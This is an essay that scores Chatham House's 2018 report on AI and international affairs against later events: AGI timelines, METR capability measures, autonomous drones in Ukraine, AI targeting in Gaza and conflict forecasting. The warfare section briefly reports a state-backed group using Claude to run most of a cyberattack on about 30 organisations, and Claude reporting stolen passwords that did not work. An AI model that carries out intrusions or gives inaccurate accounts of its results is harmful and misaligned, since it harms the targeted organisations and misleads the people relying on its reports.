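# Chatham House's 2018 report "Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs: Disruption Anticipated", checked against later events

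## The report, its view of AI's future and how to score it

In June 2018 Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs* (Cummings, Roff and colleagues, 2018), a report on how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect relations between states. The report covers war, the economy and human security, which means the safety and basic needs of people as opposed to the defence of states. It uses "AI" in the usual broad sense, for computer systems that do things that normally take human intelligence, such as seeing, understanding speech and making decisions. It covers the 10 to 15 years after publication, a period that ends between 2028 and 2033, so any verdict in December 2026 is interim.

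Five people wrote the report. Jacob Parakilas and Hannah Bryce, who both worked at Chatham House, wrote the introduction and conclusions. M. L. (Missy) Cummings, an engineer at Duke University and former US Navy fighter pilot, wrote the chapter on warfare. Heather Roff, a researcher in politics and international relations at Oxford, wrote the one on human security, and Kenneth Cukier, a senior editor at *The Economist*, wrote the one on the economy.

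Chatham House first published Cummings's chapter in January 2017 and Roff's in May 2017, then the full report on 14 June 2018, according to Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018), the institute's web page for the report. Cummings's chapter changed in between, since the 2018 version covers a self-driving Uber car killing a pedestrian in March 2018. June 2018 is therefore a fair starting date for her forecasts too, though the wording of some may be older.

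The authors wrote that they were not offering "specific predictions for the progress of discrete technological avenues", so failing to foresee a particular invention is not in itself an error. The report can still be checked, because the introduction and every chapter state plainly what AI would and would not do. The authors also named subjects they had left out: medicine, public health, law, and the use of AI for disinformation or to interfere in elections. They thought that AI might transform the first three in the coming decades, and they planned later work on disinformation. Their absence is not a miss, although Roff touches on medical diagnosis and her claims about it can be checked.

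### Sorting the claims

The authors are not equally responsible for every claim the report makes about the future. Some of its best-known numbers come from banks and consultancies, and some of its gloomiest passages are conditional.

| Kind of statement | Example | What a check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Own forecast: the authors describe the future in their own voice | Human-level AI will take "decades, or perhaps centuries" | Whether the authors were right |
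| Relayed forecast: the authors pass on someone else's figure | The consultancy PwC thought AI could make world GDP up to 14 per cent higher in 2030 | Whether PwC was right |
| Conditional warning: something could happen if a trend continues or nobody acts | Militaries that neglect AI might end up leasing critical services from Google, Amazon or Facebook | Whether the condition held, and then whether the outcome followed |
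| Recommendation | Governments should invest in home-grown AI talent | Whether anyone took the advice, which is neither true nor false |

The report makes six recommendations, which Cummings and Roff (2018) summarized in *Artificial Intelligence in International Affairs* on the day of publication. The recommendations cover home-grown talent, funding for humanitarian AI, public understanding of AI, ties between public and private developers, codes of practice, and the design of human-machine interfaces.

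Each forecast can receive one of five verdicts: borne out, partly borne out, not borne out, not yet due, or too vague to score. Forecasters often prefer a numerical score. A common one is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)² over a set of forecasts, where p is the probability the forecaster gave an event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Cummings and her co-authors used words such as "likely", "unlikely" and "a good chance" instead of probabilities. If they called an event unlikely and it happened, a grader who reads "unlikely" as 10 per cent would score the forecast 0.81, while one who reads it as 30 per cent would score it 0.49. The average would therefore depend as much on how the grader interprets these words as on how accurate the forecasts were. Many of the claims also lack a date, so a grader would not know when to record the outcome.

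By contrast, anyone can grade the January 2026 forecast that Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She forecast the length of software task that the best AI model would complete half the time at the end of the year, measured in hours of a human expert's time. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40.

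Cummings wrote that letting a drone decide for itself whether a target meets the criteria for releasing a weapon was "still several years away". Counting from January 2017, "several years" could mean 2020 or 2025. It is also unclear whether she meant that the technology would work, that an army would field it, or that a government would permit it. Almost any date of first use would fit the forecast, so it deserves little credit for a match.

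### A "somewhat mundane" technology

All the chapters treat AI as a collection of narrow tools. The report called the AI of 2018 "somewhat mundane" and said it would very likely stay so for the foreseeable future. It described fairly minor advances with practical benefits in particular areas, such as Google Translate, and no AI of general application. Parakilas and Bryce's reason was that computers handled far more data than people could, but only within tight limits. They wrote that a child can recognise a cat from any angle, while a program that had sorted thousands of cat pictures could fail when something hid the cat's face.

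Later events did not bear out this forecast. "Foreseeable future" has no end date, but the contrast between narrow and general AI is definite enough to check, and it stopped holding within five years. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Meta, Anthropic and Google followed with their own large language models in 2023 (Erskine and Miller, 2026, *Computer says, "war"*). These models predict the next piece of a text, and a single model can translate, write software and summarise intelligence. By the end of 2024, American defence and intelligence agencies had access to the same families of models that the public was using to draft emails.

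The best-measured change since then is how fast the models have improved. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

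Two outsiders have reviewed METR's method. METR had treated the human completion times as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) let them vary and counted the human attempts that failed. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger human experts, a possible bias that remains untested.

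The other check concerns what a tenfold gain means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes, so the correction mainly affects the older part of the curve.

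Like Chatham House, specialists have misjudged the pace of AI progress. By March 2026 a new Claude model had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor ten weeks earlier, and Cotra called her January forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the median of her January forecast, though it comes from different tasks.

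### "Decades, or perhaps centuries"

Parakilas and Bryce defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to do any cognitive or operational task that now needs human intelligence. They thought it would take "decades, or perhaps centuries". The summary also argues that AGI would require advances in every part of the field, in hardware, software and even the understanding of what cognition is.

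The verdict on the forecast is "not yet due". "Decades" means at least two, so the forecast can't be confirmed before 2038, which is beyond the end of the report's own window. The verdict will change before then only if AGI arrives, which would refute the forecast.

The supporting argument already looks weak, because AI has recently improved at coding and mathematics without anyone first settling what cognition is. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven those gains, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. It works well in those fields because a computer can check the answers. Whether it can lead all the way to AGI is uncertain, since it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to show.

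AI's future now depends heavily on whether AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this question at the company that makes Claude. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the evaluators concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

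In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that the assessment made him expect AI to take over AI research sooner, which he calls a strong update. It changed his view less on whether progress would then keep accelerating by itself. That would require better models to supply more research labour, the labour to produce more effective research, and the research to produce better models. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit the second step. The doubling of speed so far rules out only the strictest form of the objection about computing power.

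Erskine and Miller are sceptical on other grounds. They call claims that AGI is here or close "unfounded", because language models imitate deliberation and judgement without having either. Their objection concerns what happens inside the machine, whereas Parakilas and Bryce defined AGI by what a system can do. On that definition, the open questions are about performance, including in the physical world, where coding tests are a poor guide. The date of AGI remains uncertain even though the pace of AI progress on checkable tasks is well established. Still, an estimate of "centuries" has become hard to defend.

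The five authors did not fully agree here either. Cukier ended his chapter by saying that robots and algorithms "will exceed human cognitive and physical performance", just as the pulley and the lever let people exceed the limits of their muscles. He may have meant one task at a time, which would be consistent with AGI being far off. He gave no date, and the claim is too vague to score.

### Artificial analysts and centaurs

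Parakilas and Bryce reasoned that governments would adopt AI only where it was at least about as effective as people at a comparable cost. They expected AI to join human analysts gradually, in teams they called centaurs, and ruled out "artificial analysts" ready to step into human jobs. Their example was the monitoring of sensors under an arms control treaty. The machine would process the data without fatigue, human specialists would catch its false alarms, and its accuracy would improve as they corrected it.

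The report has been right about artificial analysts so far. The research institute Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, which is closer to a policy analyst's job than most benchmarks are. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

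OpenAI's record of its own research shows how uneven AI's abilities are. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that the company's agents, models that carry out a task step by step without supervision, finished 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI says people "are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). Cost can also be an obstacle, as some researchers run up agent bills of $23,000 a day.

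However, the margin is shrinking. OpenAI's figure has risen from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent. A year ago, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests. It now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though its staff have not yet found a design they would use. The report's forecast period runs until at least June 2028, and the forecast could fail before then.

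Later events partly support the claim that centaurs offered "the most promise". Governments have chosen to pair people with AI. When Anthropic and the data company Palantir brought Claude to American intelligence agencies in November 2024, Palantir promised to improve analysis and help officials make decisions, with the officials still in their posts. The weak point is the human half of the team. Erskine and Miller point to automation bias, the tendency to trust and follow a computer's output, and they expect it to get worse as models sound more human. If the human stops checking the machine's work, the team loses the advantage that Parakilas and Bryce described.

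Their own introduction contains evidence for this. It recounts the May 2016 crash in which a Tesla in self-driving mode hit a truck that its sensors could not tell from the bright sky. Investigators put the ultimate responsibility on the driver, who had failed to supervise the car. The driver and car were also a centaur, and they failed at the point where the human was meant to step in. Parakilas and Bryce drew the sound lesson that interfaces need extreme care in design and testing, but they still treated pairing humans with machines as the safe way forward.

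### Three roles for AI

The report divides AI's uses in international affairs into three roles. In analytical roles, AI interprets data. In predictive roles, it forecasts events or other parties' moves. In operational roles, it acts in the physical world, as driverless vehicles, robots and autonomous weapons do. The report makes a forecast about size or timing for each role.

The introduction to "Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs" predicts that analytical uses of AI will have an effect "attenuated rather than transformative". Intelligence services already use AI to collect and analyse information, which Erskine and Miller count as an indirect influence on decisions about war. But the predicted size of the effect is too vague to score, because the authors named no decision, budget or staffing level that would look different if the effect had been transformative, and the introduction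 also predicts that AI will become ever more important to how policymakers understand the world.

The report expected predictive uses of AI to have sharper effects, but later. It observed that algorithms did not yet necessarily beat human forecasters, and doubted that there would ever be one clear standard of success. The consultancy Rhombus Power, and contractors working with US special forces, have reportedly tried out systems that anticipate an adversary's attacks. These trials are still some way from a government basing policy on their output, and the forecast is not yet due. The report also warned that a power gap could open between states with such systems and states without them, if the systems become accurate enough and leaders trust them. Both conditions must be met before the warning can be tested.

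"Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs" predicted that operational uses of AI were "unlikely to fully materialize in the near term" because the regulatory, ethical and technical hurdles were very high, although progress in overcoming them was rapid. The word "fully" makes this forecast too vague to score, since it would fit a city full of driverless taxis as well as a city with none. The report's narrower claims about weapons are easier to check.

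### Who decides at the top

Parakilas and Bryce thought it "safe to assume" that AI would not replace humans at the top level of decision-making. They expected it to increasingly shape the conditions in which leaders decide, by changing what leaders know and how fast they must act. Both predictions have held up. No government has handed its highest decisions to a machine, and Erskine and Miller, who study how AI enters the choice to go to war, call a more direct role for existing systems in that choice "imminent and inevitable". Where AI only advises, they expect humans to still make the final decision.

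They make one exception, for a state that automates its self-defence. It could find that a machine has in effect started a war, for instance through an automatic reply to a cyberattack or an encounter between two uncrewed submarines that escalates. Parakilas and Bryce noted that machine speed might matter in space, in cyberspace and against hypersonic missiles, but they treated it as a question of military performance and did not connect it with who decides.

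Erskine and Miller worry more about leaders who make the decision only formally. A president who mistakes a model's output for reasoned judgement may follow it and later blame it for the decision. The 2018 forecast would still count as correct, because it was about who holds the office and signs the order.

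## Warfare: autonomous weapons and the commercial lead in technology

In her chapter on warfare, Cummings argues that machines could not yet judge when to fire a weapon, and that the engineers who might change that were leaving defence companies for car makers and technology firms.

### Why firing a weapon is hard for a machine

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. Cummings distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones, which follow fixed if-then rules and always respond to the same input in the same way. An autonomous system estimates probabilities from its sensor data, so its response can vary. It needs a model of its surroundings that it keeps updating. A drone flying from one point to another needs little more than maps, satellite positioning and radar, but a driverless car has to track every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and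 guess where each will be in a few seconds.

Cummings and colleagues arrange reasoning on a ladder, adapted from a 1983 classification by the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Uncertainty increases with each rung:

- **Skills** are quick physical responses, such as holding an aircraft level. A computer does this by measuring the gap between the actual and the intended state and correcting it.
- **Rules** are stored procedures, such as the checklist a pilot follows when a fire light comes on. The Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, works at this level when it loses contact and lands itself.
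- **Knowledge** is needed when no procedure fits. In 2009 an airline captain who had lost both engines over New York had to picture how each option would play out, and chose to land on the Hudson River.
- **Expertise** adds judgement and intuition, which let a person decide quickly when the situation is unclear and there is no time to compare every option.

Computers do well at the lower levels because engineers can write down the equations or the rules. At higher levels, it is hard to know which rule applies. Cummings argued that machine learning does not remove this difficulty, because programs that learn from past examples are "brittle" and may fail in situations only slightly different from those examples.

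Attacks on fixed targets fall below the top of the ladder, and many countries already had missiles that could hit such a target on a military base. Cummings's test was whether a drone could tell from live video that it had found a specific person and that its weapon would kill only that person, and she concluded that it could not.

Cummings supported this claim with two figures on image recognition. One program had named objects correctly 15.8 per cent of the time when choosing among about 22,000 categories, and others had reached 60 to 70 per cent with 1,000 categories. These figures came from papers published in 2012 and 2014 and were out of date. Microsoft researchers had reached almost 30 per cent on the larger task by 2014. Google's best network scored about 83 per cent on the smaller task in 2017, and Facebook's reached 85 per cent in May 2018, a month before the report came out. Cummings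 also wrote that both studies needed ten million labelled images, but the 2012 paper is best known for learning from ten million images without labels.

Newer figures would not have overturned her answer, because naming the main object in a photograph is much easier than identifying a person in a moving vehicle. The self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 had failed at an even simpler task. But the newer figures do undermine her view that progress was slow, which affects how far away "several years" should have seemed.

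### What drones now do without an operator

Drones in Ukraine now routinely guide themselves onto targets that a human chose. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small attack drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot steers it towards a target, selects the target on a screen and waits for a red flash showing that the drone has locked on. An onboard computer then flies the last 500 metres by itself, which makes the drone hard to jam. The basic idea is much older than Cummings's chapter. In the 1980s, American Tomahawk cruise missiles navigated by matching camera images to stored pictures of the terrain, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study of Russian long-range weapons.

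Machines have also begun to choose targets. In the best-known early case, the UN panel that monitors sanctions on Libya reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had pursued retreating fighters the year before and could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had killed anyone in that mode.

Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, has made a more definite claim. He described a one-off test in which quadcopters flew to the front and switched to a "Terminator" mode, attacking any target they detected in a set area. Tyson (2026), in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, says the test took place in 2024 and used ten drones. Piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні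 дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), which also quotes a Ukrainian commander as saying that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. The evidence is thin because the press accounts go back to one executive whose company sells drones, and the deaths are inferred from what the piloted drones saw afterwards. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) rightly presented the story as a manufacturer's claim.

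The reports from 2026 describe regular use, mostly by Russia. In July Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military technology specialist known as "Flash", said that Russia had begun mass use of an autonomous version of its Molniya attack drone in the Zaporizhzhia region (Kostenko, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, 2026). In August Katola reported that Ukrainian investigators had found an Nvidia computer module and readable object-recognition software in a drone's wreckage (*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, 2026). The software is good evidence that the drone could recognise objects, but weaker evidence that no operator was involved in the attack.

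On 2 December Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. The danger to civilians is greatest when jamming cuts the drone's links. Beskrestnov says one program then keeps the drone searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, while another makes it strike anywhere (*Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a summary of a *Financial Times* report). On 3 December a jet-powered drone hit a shopping centre in a residential part of Kyiv and killed at least four people.

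None of these weapons passes Cummings's test. The Lupynis drone's makers say it recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects, which are kinds of target, not individuals. Kokhanovskyy's drones attacked whatever they found, so whoever set the area's boundary had to decide in advance that everything inside it was a legitimate target. The machine then only had to detect a shape and fly at it, which are tasks on the lower rungs of the ladder.

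The "several years" forecast is too vague to score, and whether the predicted event has happened depends on the criteria a target has to meet. If the criteria can be as loose as "anything in this area", it happened between three and nine years after Cummings first published the chapter, depending on which report one believes. If they require the right person and no bystanders, there is still no good evidence that it has happened. Cummings also wrote that it would be "many years" before AI could approximate human intelligence in conditions like the fog of war, and that forecast is not yet due.

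She had good reasons to think the judgement was hard, but armies have not waited for machines to do it well. Jamming gives them a strong incentive to go ahead, since a drone that needs its operator may be lost when the link fails. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that such incentives will "completely push aside human targeting". President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

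### When AI proposes and a person approves

Cummings wrote more about machines that decide alone than about software that suggests targets for people to approve. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They also said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

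If the officers' account is accurate, the system failed both parts of Cummings's test even with a person in the loop, because it marked some people wrongly and commanders accepted the deaths of bystanders as a matter of policy. How much of Gaza's civilian toll is due to AI is unknown. People set the limits on acceptable deaths, but software that supplies thousands of names lets them apply those limits far more often.

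### The balance of power and cyberweapons

Parakilas and Bryce argued in the introduction that autonomous weapons would not necessarily change the balance of power by themselves. An autonomous strike aircraft can stay in the air longer than a piloted one and is more expendable, but it is less flexible. They thought that in the near term a military with autonomous systems might be "only marginally more capable than one without".

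Later events partly bear this out. Russia and Ukraine both have AI-guided drones, and neither had made major gains in the months before June 2026. However, *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Syzov, 2026) reports that Ukraine was regaining more ground than it lost for the first time since 2023. Experts partly credited drones that hit Russian forces on their way to the front, including an AI-enabled system called Hornet. The effect of autonomy is hard to separate from the effect of having many cheap drones with longer range. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis drone, says that AI can make its user "10,000 times more effective", but this is a sales claim, not a measurement. Still, "marginally" seems to understate the effect of a technology that keeps a drone on course after its radio link has failed.

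"Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs" names one possible exception, cyberweapons with autonomy and machine learning. The word "possible" makes the claim too vague to score, but cyberweapons were a good candidate. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. The attackers got into only a few of their targets, and Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work. The operation was also espionage, so it provides little evidence about whether such tools could decide a war.

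### Driverless cars and driverless army vehicles

Cummings's second argument starts from research budgets. Aerospace and defence companies worldwide spent about 15 per cent as much on research as information and communication companies did, and about a third as much as car makers. Engineers moved to the better-funded companies. Uber hired 40 robotics specialists from Carnegie Mellon University in 2015, and Google bought Boston Dynamics, once the leading American military robotics company. Cummings expected militaries to fall behind and to field systems without enough testing.

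She also blamed the armed forces' preferences. The US Navy had developed the X-47 as an autonomous combat aircraft, then planned to use it to refuel other planes. The Air Force was considering building more F-22 fighters, which cost $68,362 an hour to fly. A Predator drone cost $3,679 an hour and could do most of the same jobs apart from air-to-air combat. In her view, many officers would accept drones only in supporting roles.

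Her example of commercial progress was the driverless car, which began as a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. She predicted that the average American would probably have a driverless vehicle before soldiers on the battlefield did. She was partly right, since civilians clearly got driverless vehicles before soldiers did. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and by April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week across several American cities. But most Americans still have neither a driverless car nor a service like this nearby.

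Ukrainian soldiers tested AI navigation on ground vehicles during a 17-hour combat mission in late August 2026. The manufacturer, Tencore, calls it the first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles (Militarnyi, *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat*, 2026). The system searches for a track, assesses whether the vehicle can get through and uses a thermal camera at night. Tencore is still working to let the vehicles continue without operator input, communications or satellite positioning.

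Cummings and Cukier disagreed in the report about when driverless cars would arrive. Cummings wrote that industry was "on the verge of commercializing driverless cars around the world", while Cukier called early industry estimates of around 2020 "unrealistic". Unlike Cummings, Cukier meant a car that can drive itself anywhere, which nobody sells yet. Waymo's cars work only in areas the company has prepared for. Cummings was right that a commercial service was close, but wrong about how fast it would spread. General Motors, whose billion-dollar purchase of the start-up Cruise she cited as a sign of the industry's momentum, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

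Military drones have not fallen behind civilian ones in the way she expected. Russian and Ukrainian drones chase moving targets under jamming, which no delivery drone has to do. The war has also drawn some of the talent in commercial technology back to military work. Azhnyuk worked in Silicon Valley and co-founded a company whose cameras let owners watch their pets and throw them treats. His present company makes what he calls "cameras that fling explosives".

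### Cheap drones and leased AI

Cummings wrote that terrorists might be able to buy drones online that were at least as capable as the military's. For small drones, this has largely proved true. Islamic State was already dropping grenades from shop-bought quadcopters over Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and armies have since come to rely on similar equipment. Kryzhanivska writes that Russia's autonomous guidance can run on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, or on a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. The trained software and the explosives are harder to buy, and terrorists cannot buy large surveillance drones online.

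She thought small companies were unlikely to build drones that could compete with the Predator. The Air Force had retired the Predator in March 2018, three months before the report appeared, and was relying on its larger successor, the Reaper. Her forecast has proved partly right. Small firms have mostly competed by making different kinds of drone, such as the Ukrainian company Warbirds' one-way attack drone, which has a range of 1,600 kilometres. But in 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril, a start-up founded in 2017 that was no longer small, and the Predator's manufacturer over Boeing and Lockheed Martin to develop uncrewed combat aircraft.

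Cummings warned that militaries that neglected AI could end up leasing it. Such leasing has since happened. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It is less clear that neglect was the cause, because the Pentagon had been running its own AI programme, Project Maven, since 2017.

Suppliers can refuse military uses of their technology. In June 2018, the month the report came out, Google told staff who had protested against its work on Maven that it would not renew the contract. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk. Cummings worried that leasing would affect military readiness. The dispute shows one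 way it can, because the government had to choose between accepting Anthropic's terms and giving up a system its staff already used.

She also observed that only a very small share of defence research money went to autonomous systems at the time. The sums have since grown. In its 2026 budget request, the Pentagon gave autonomy its own category for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion, which covers purchases as well as research. That is still little more than 1 per cent of a total request of about a trillion dollars.

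### A ban, or rules short of one

Cummings doubted that a ban on autonomous weapons would work. It was unclear whether the "weapon" meant the missile or the drone carrying it, and the software that guides a missile would probably be very similar to the software that delivers a parcel. The Nvidia module and the hobbyist's computer in Russian drones support her doubt, because a government cannot keep such parts off the market without also denying them to students and factories. They are weaker evidence against a rule on how weapons are used. States could forbid attacks in which no person chose the target and leave the components legal, though inspectors would struggle to tell from the hardware whether a person had chosen it.

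Parakilas and Bryce were more open to a ban on autonomous weapons. They accepted that it probably would not stop private companies from developing the technology, but thought that moving towards one "could be a useful strategy". They hoped that settling whether a machine may decide to kill would leave room to discuss AI's many non-lethal uses.

Cummings, now at George Mason University, has kept her position and added to it. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Cummings (2026) argues that AI weapons will share the faults of self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and defects that stay hidden until the system is in use. She considers generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, "highly unsuitable" for weapons because it reasons unreliably and cannot check its own work. She still prefers strict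 testing and governance to outright bans because AI has many civilian uses. Since simulations can miss hidden defects, she wants governments to build physical test ranges and agree on common evaluation standards.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva decided to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but the conference did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

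## Human security: foreseeing crises, planning relief and protecting people

In the 1990s the UN began to describe human security as freedom from fear and freedom from want. Its 1994 *Human Development Report* listed seven parts, from food and health to political rights, and critics complained that such a broad concept excluded almost nothing. In her chapter of the Chatham House report, Roff replied that the practical problem was instead that agencies could not see threats coming or plan a response, and lacked the capacity to act. She thought it "reasonable to estimate" that AI would be able to overcome all three constraints "in the coming years".

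The period covered by that forecast has not yet ended. By December 2026 AI had clearly improved flood warnings but had done much less to help predict war. The main limits on relief were money and politics, and AI does little to ease either.

### What EMBERS forecast

Roff's main evidence that AI could foresee crises was EMBERS, an American system that forecast protests, disease outbreaks and elections. She wrote that it predicted key events up to eight days ahead with 94 per cent accuracy.

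*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) describes how EMBERS worked in ten Latin American countries. The system collected news, blogs, tweets, food prices and exchange rates, and worked out which places and dates the texts referred to. Several models then searched the material separately. One looked for calls to protest, and another learned new vocabulary from Twitter, which let it detect Venezuelan anger over a toilet paper shortage in 2014. The last stage merged duplicates and sent out alerts, each giving a date, a city, the group involved and the reason. Analysts at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, listed the protests that newspapers reported, and the evaluators matched alerts to that list.

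The 94 per cent figure is EMBERS's precision, the share of its alerts that matched a real event. Its recall, the share of real events that had an alert, was 65 per cent in the same period, so it missed about a third of them. Both figures appear in Virginia Tech's project flyer, *EMBERS*, which also gives an average lead time of 7.54 days. That is probably the source of Roff's "up to eight days". Lead time was the gap between an alert and the first news report, so an alert could count even if the protest had already happened. A year later, precision had fallen to 87 per cent and recall had risen to 79 per cent. The operators could raise one figure and lower the other by sending more or fewer alerts, so either figure is misleading alone.

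EMBERS was still better than guessing from past rates. In 2013 it made almost twice as many forecasts that were right in every detail as a model based on the previous three months. But it missed the start of Brazil's mass protests that June. In March 2015 it also did not predict the size of another wave of protests there, partly because its new date-reading software handled Portuguese badly.

Roff wrote that EMBERS far outstripped political science's ability to predict and explain war, but EMBERS forecast protests, which is a different task. The ten countries it covered had hundreds of protests a month, and organisers usually announce the big ones. Muthiah and colleagues thought it might be impossible to forecast the start of rare shocks such as the rise of Islamic State, which are much closer to the crises Roff had in mind.

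### Forecasting war

The best public test of war forecasting comes from VIEWS, an early-warning system run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. In its first competition, teams forecast changes in the number of deaths from armed conflict. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most models did worse than a forecast of no change on common measures. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reports that a forecast combining the entries was significantly better than the average entry.

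For the second competition, 13 teams gave a probability for every possible death toll. A 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths averages out at 1.2, and a forecast of "1.2 deaths" would hide the danger. The main score was

∫ (F(x) − H(x − y))² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, y is the actual number, and H is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. It extends the Brier score to outcomes with many possible values, and lower is again better.

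The organisers' toughest baseline was "conflictology", which treats the death tolls of the past 12 months as the possible outcomes for each coming month. PRIO reported that, as of February 2025, this baseline led the rankings for both countries and local areas, ahead of every research team.

A group at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich later ranked first among all contributions for local areas over the full test year, July 2024 to June 2025. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) also scored their models on six earlier years, using squares about 55 kilometres wide across Africa and the Middle East. The table compares their main model with the best simple baseline for each year.

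| Year | Main model's score | Best baseline's score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.1300 | 0.1443 | 9.9% |
| 2019 | 0.1010 | 0.1068 | 5.4% |
| 2020 | 0.1180 | 0.1230 | 4.1% |
| 2021 | 0.9246 | 0.9279 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.1274 | 1.1311 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.2147 | 0.2234 | 3.9% |

Mittermaier and colleagues argue that the small gaps in scores probably reflect sizeable differences in quality, because over 99 per cent of the monthly observations have no deaths, which makes all the scores similar. Their simulations support this argument. But the advantage nearly disappeared in 2021 and 2022, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, when a good warning would have been most useful.

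The models also predict where people will die better than when, though they can still spread the risk over too wide an area. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) looks at the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, where VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares. Only seven squares reached that level. A rival model, which matches current patterns of violence to similar ones in the past, predicted that eight would.

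### Floods, and machines that read

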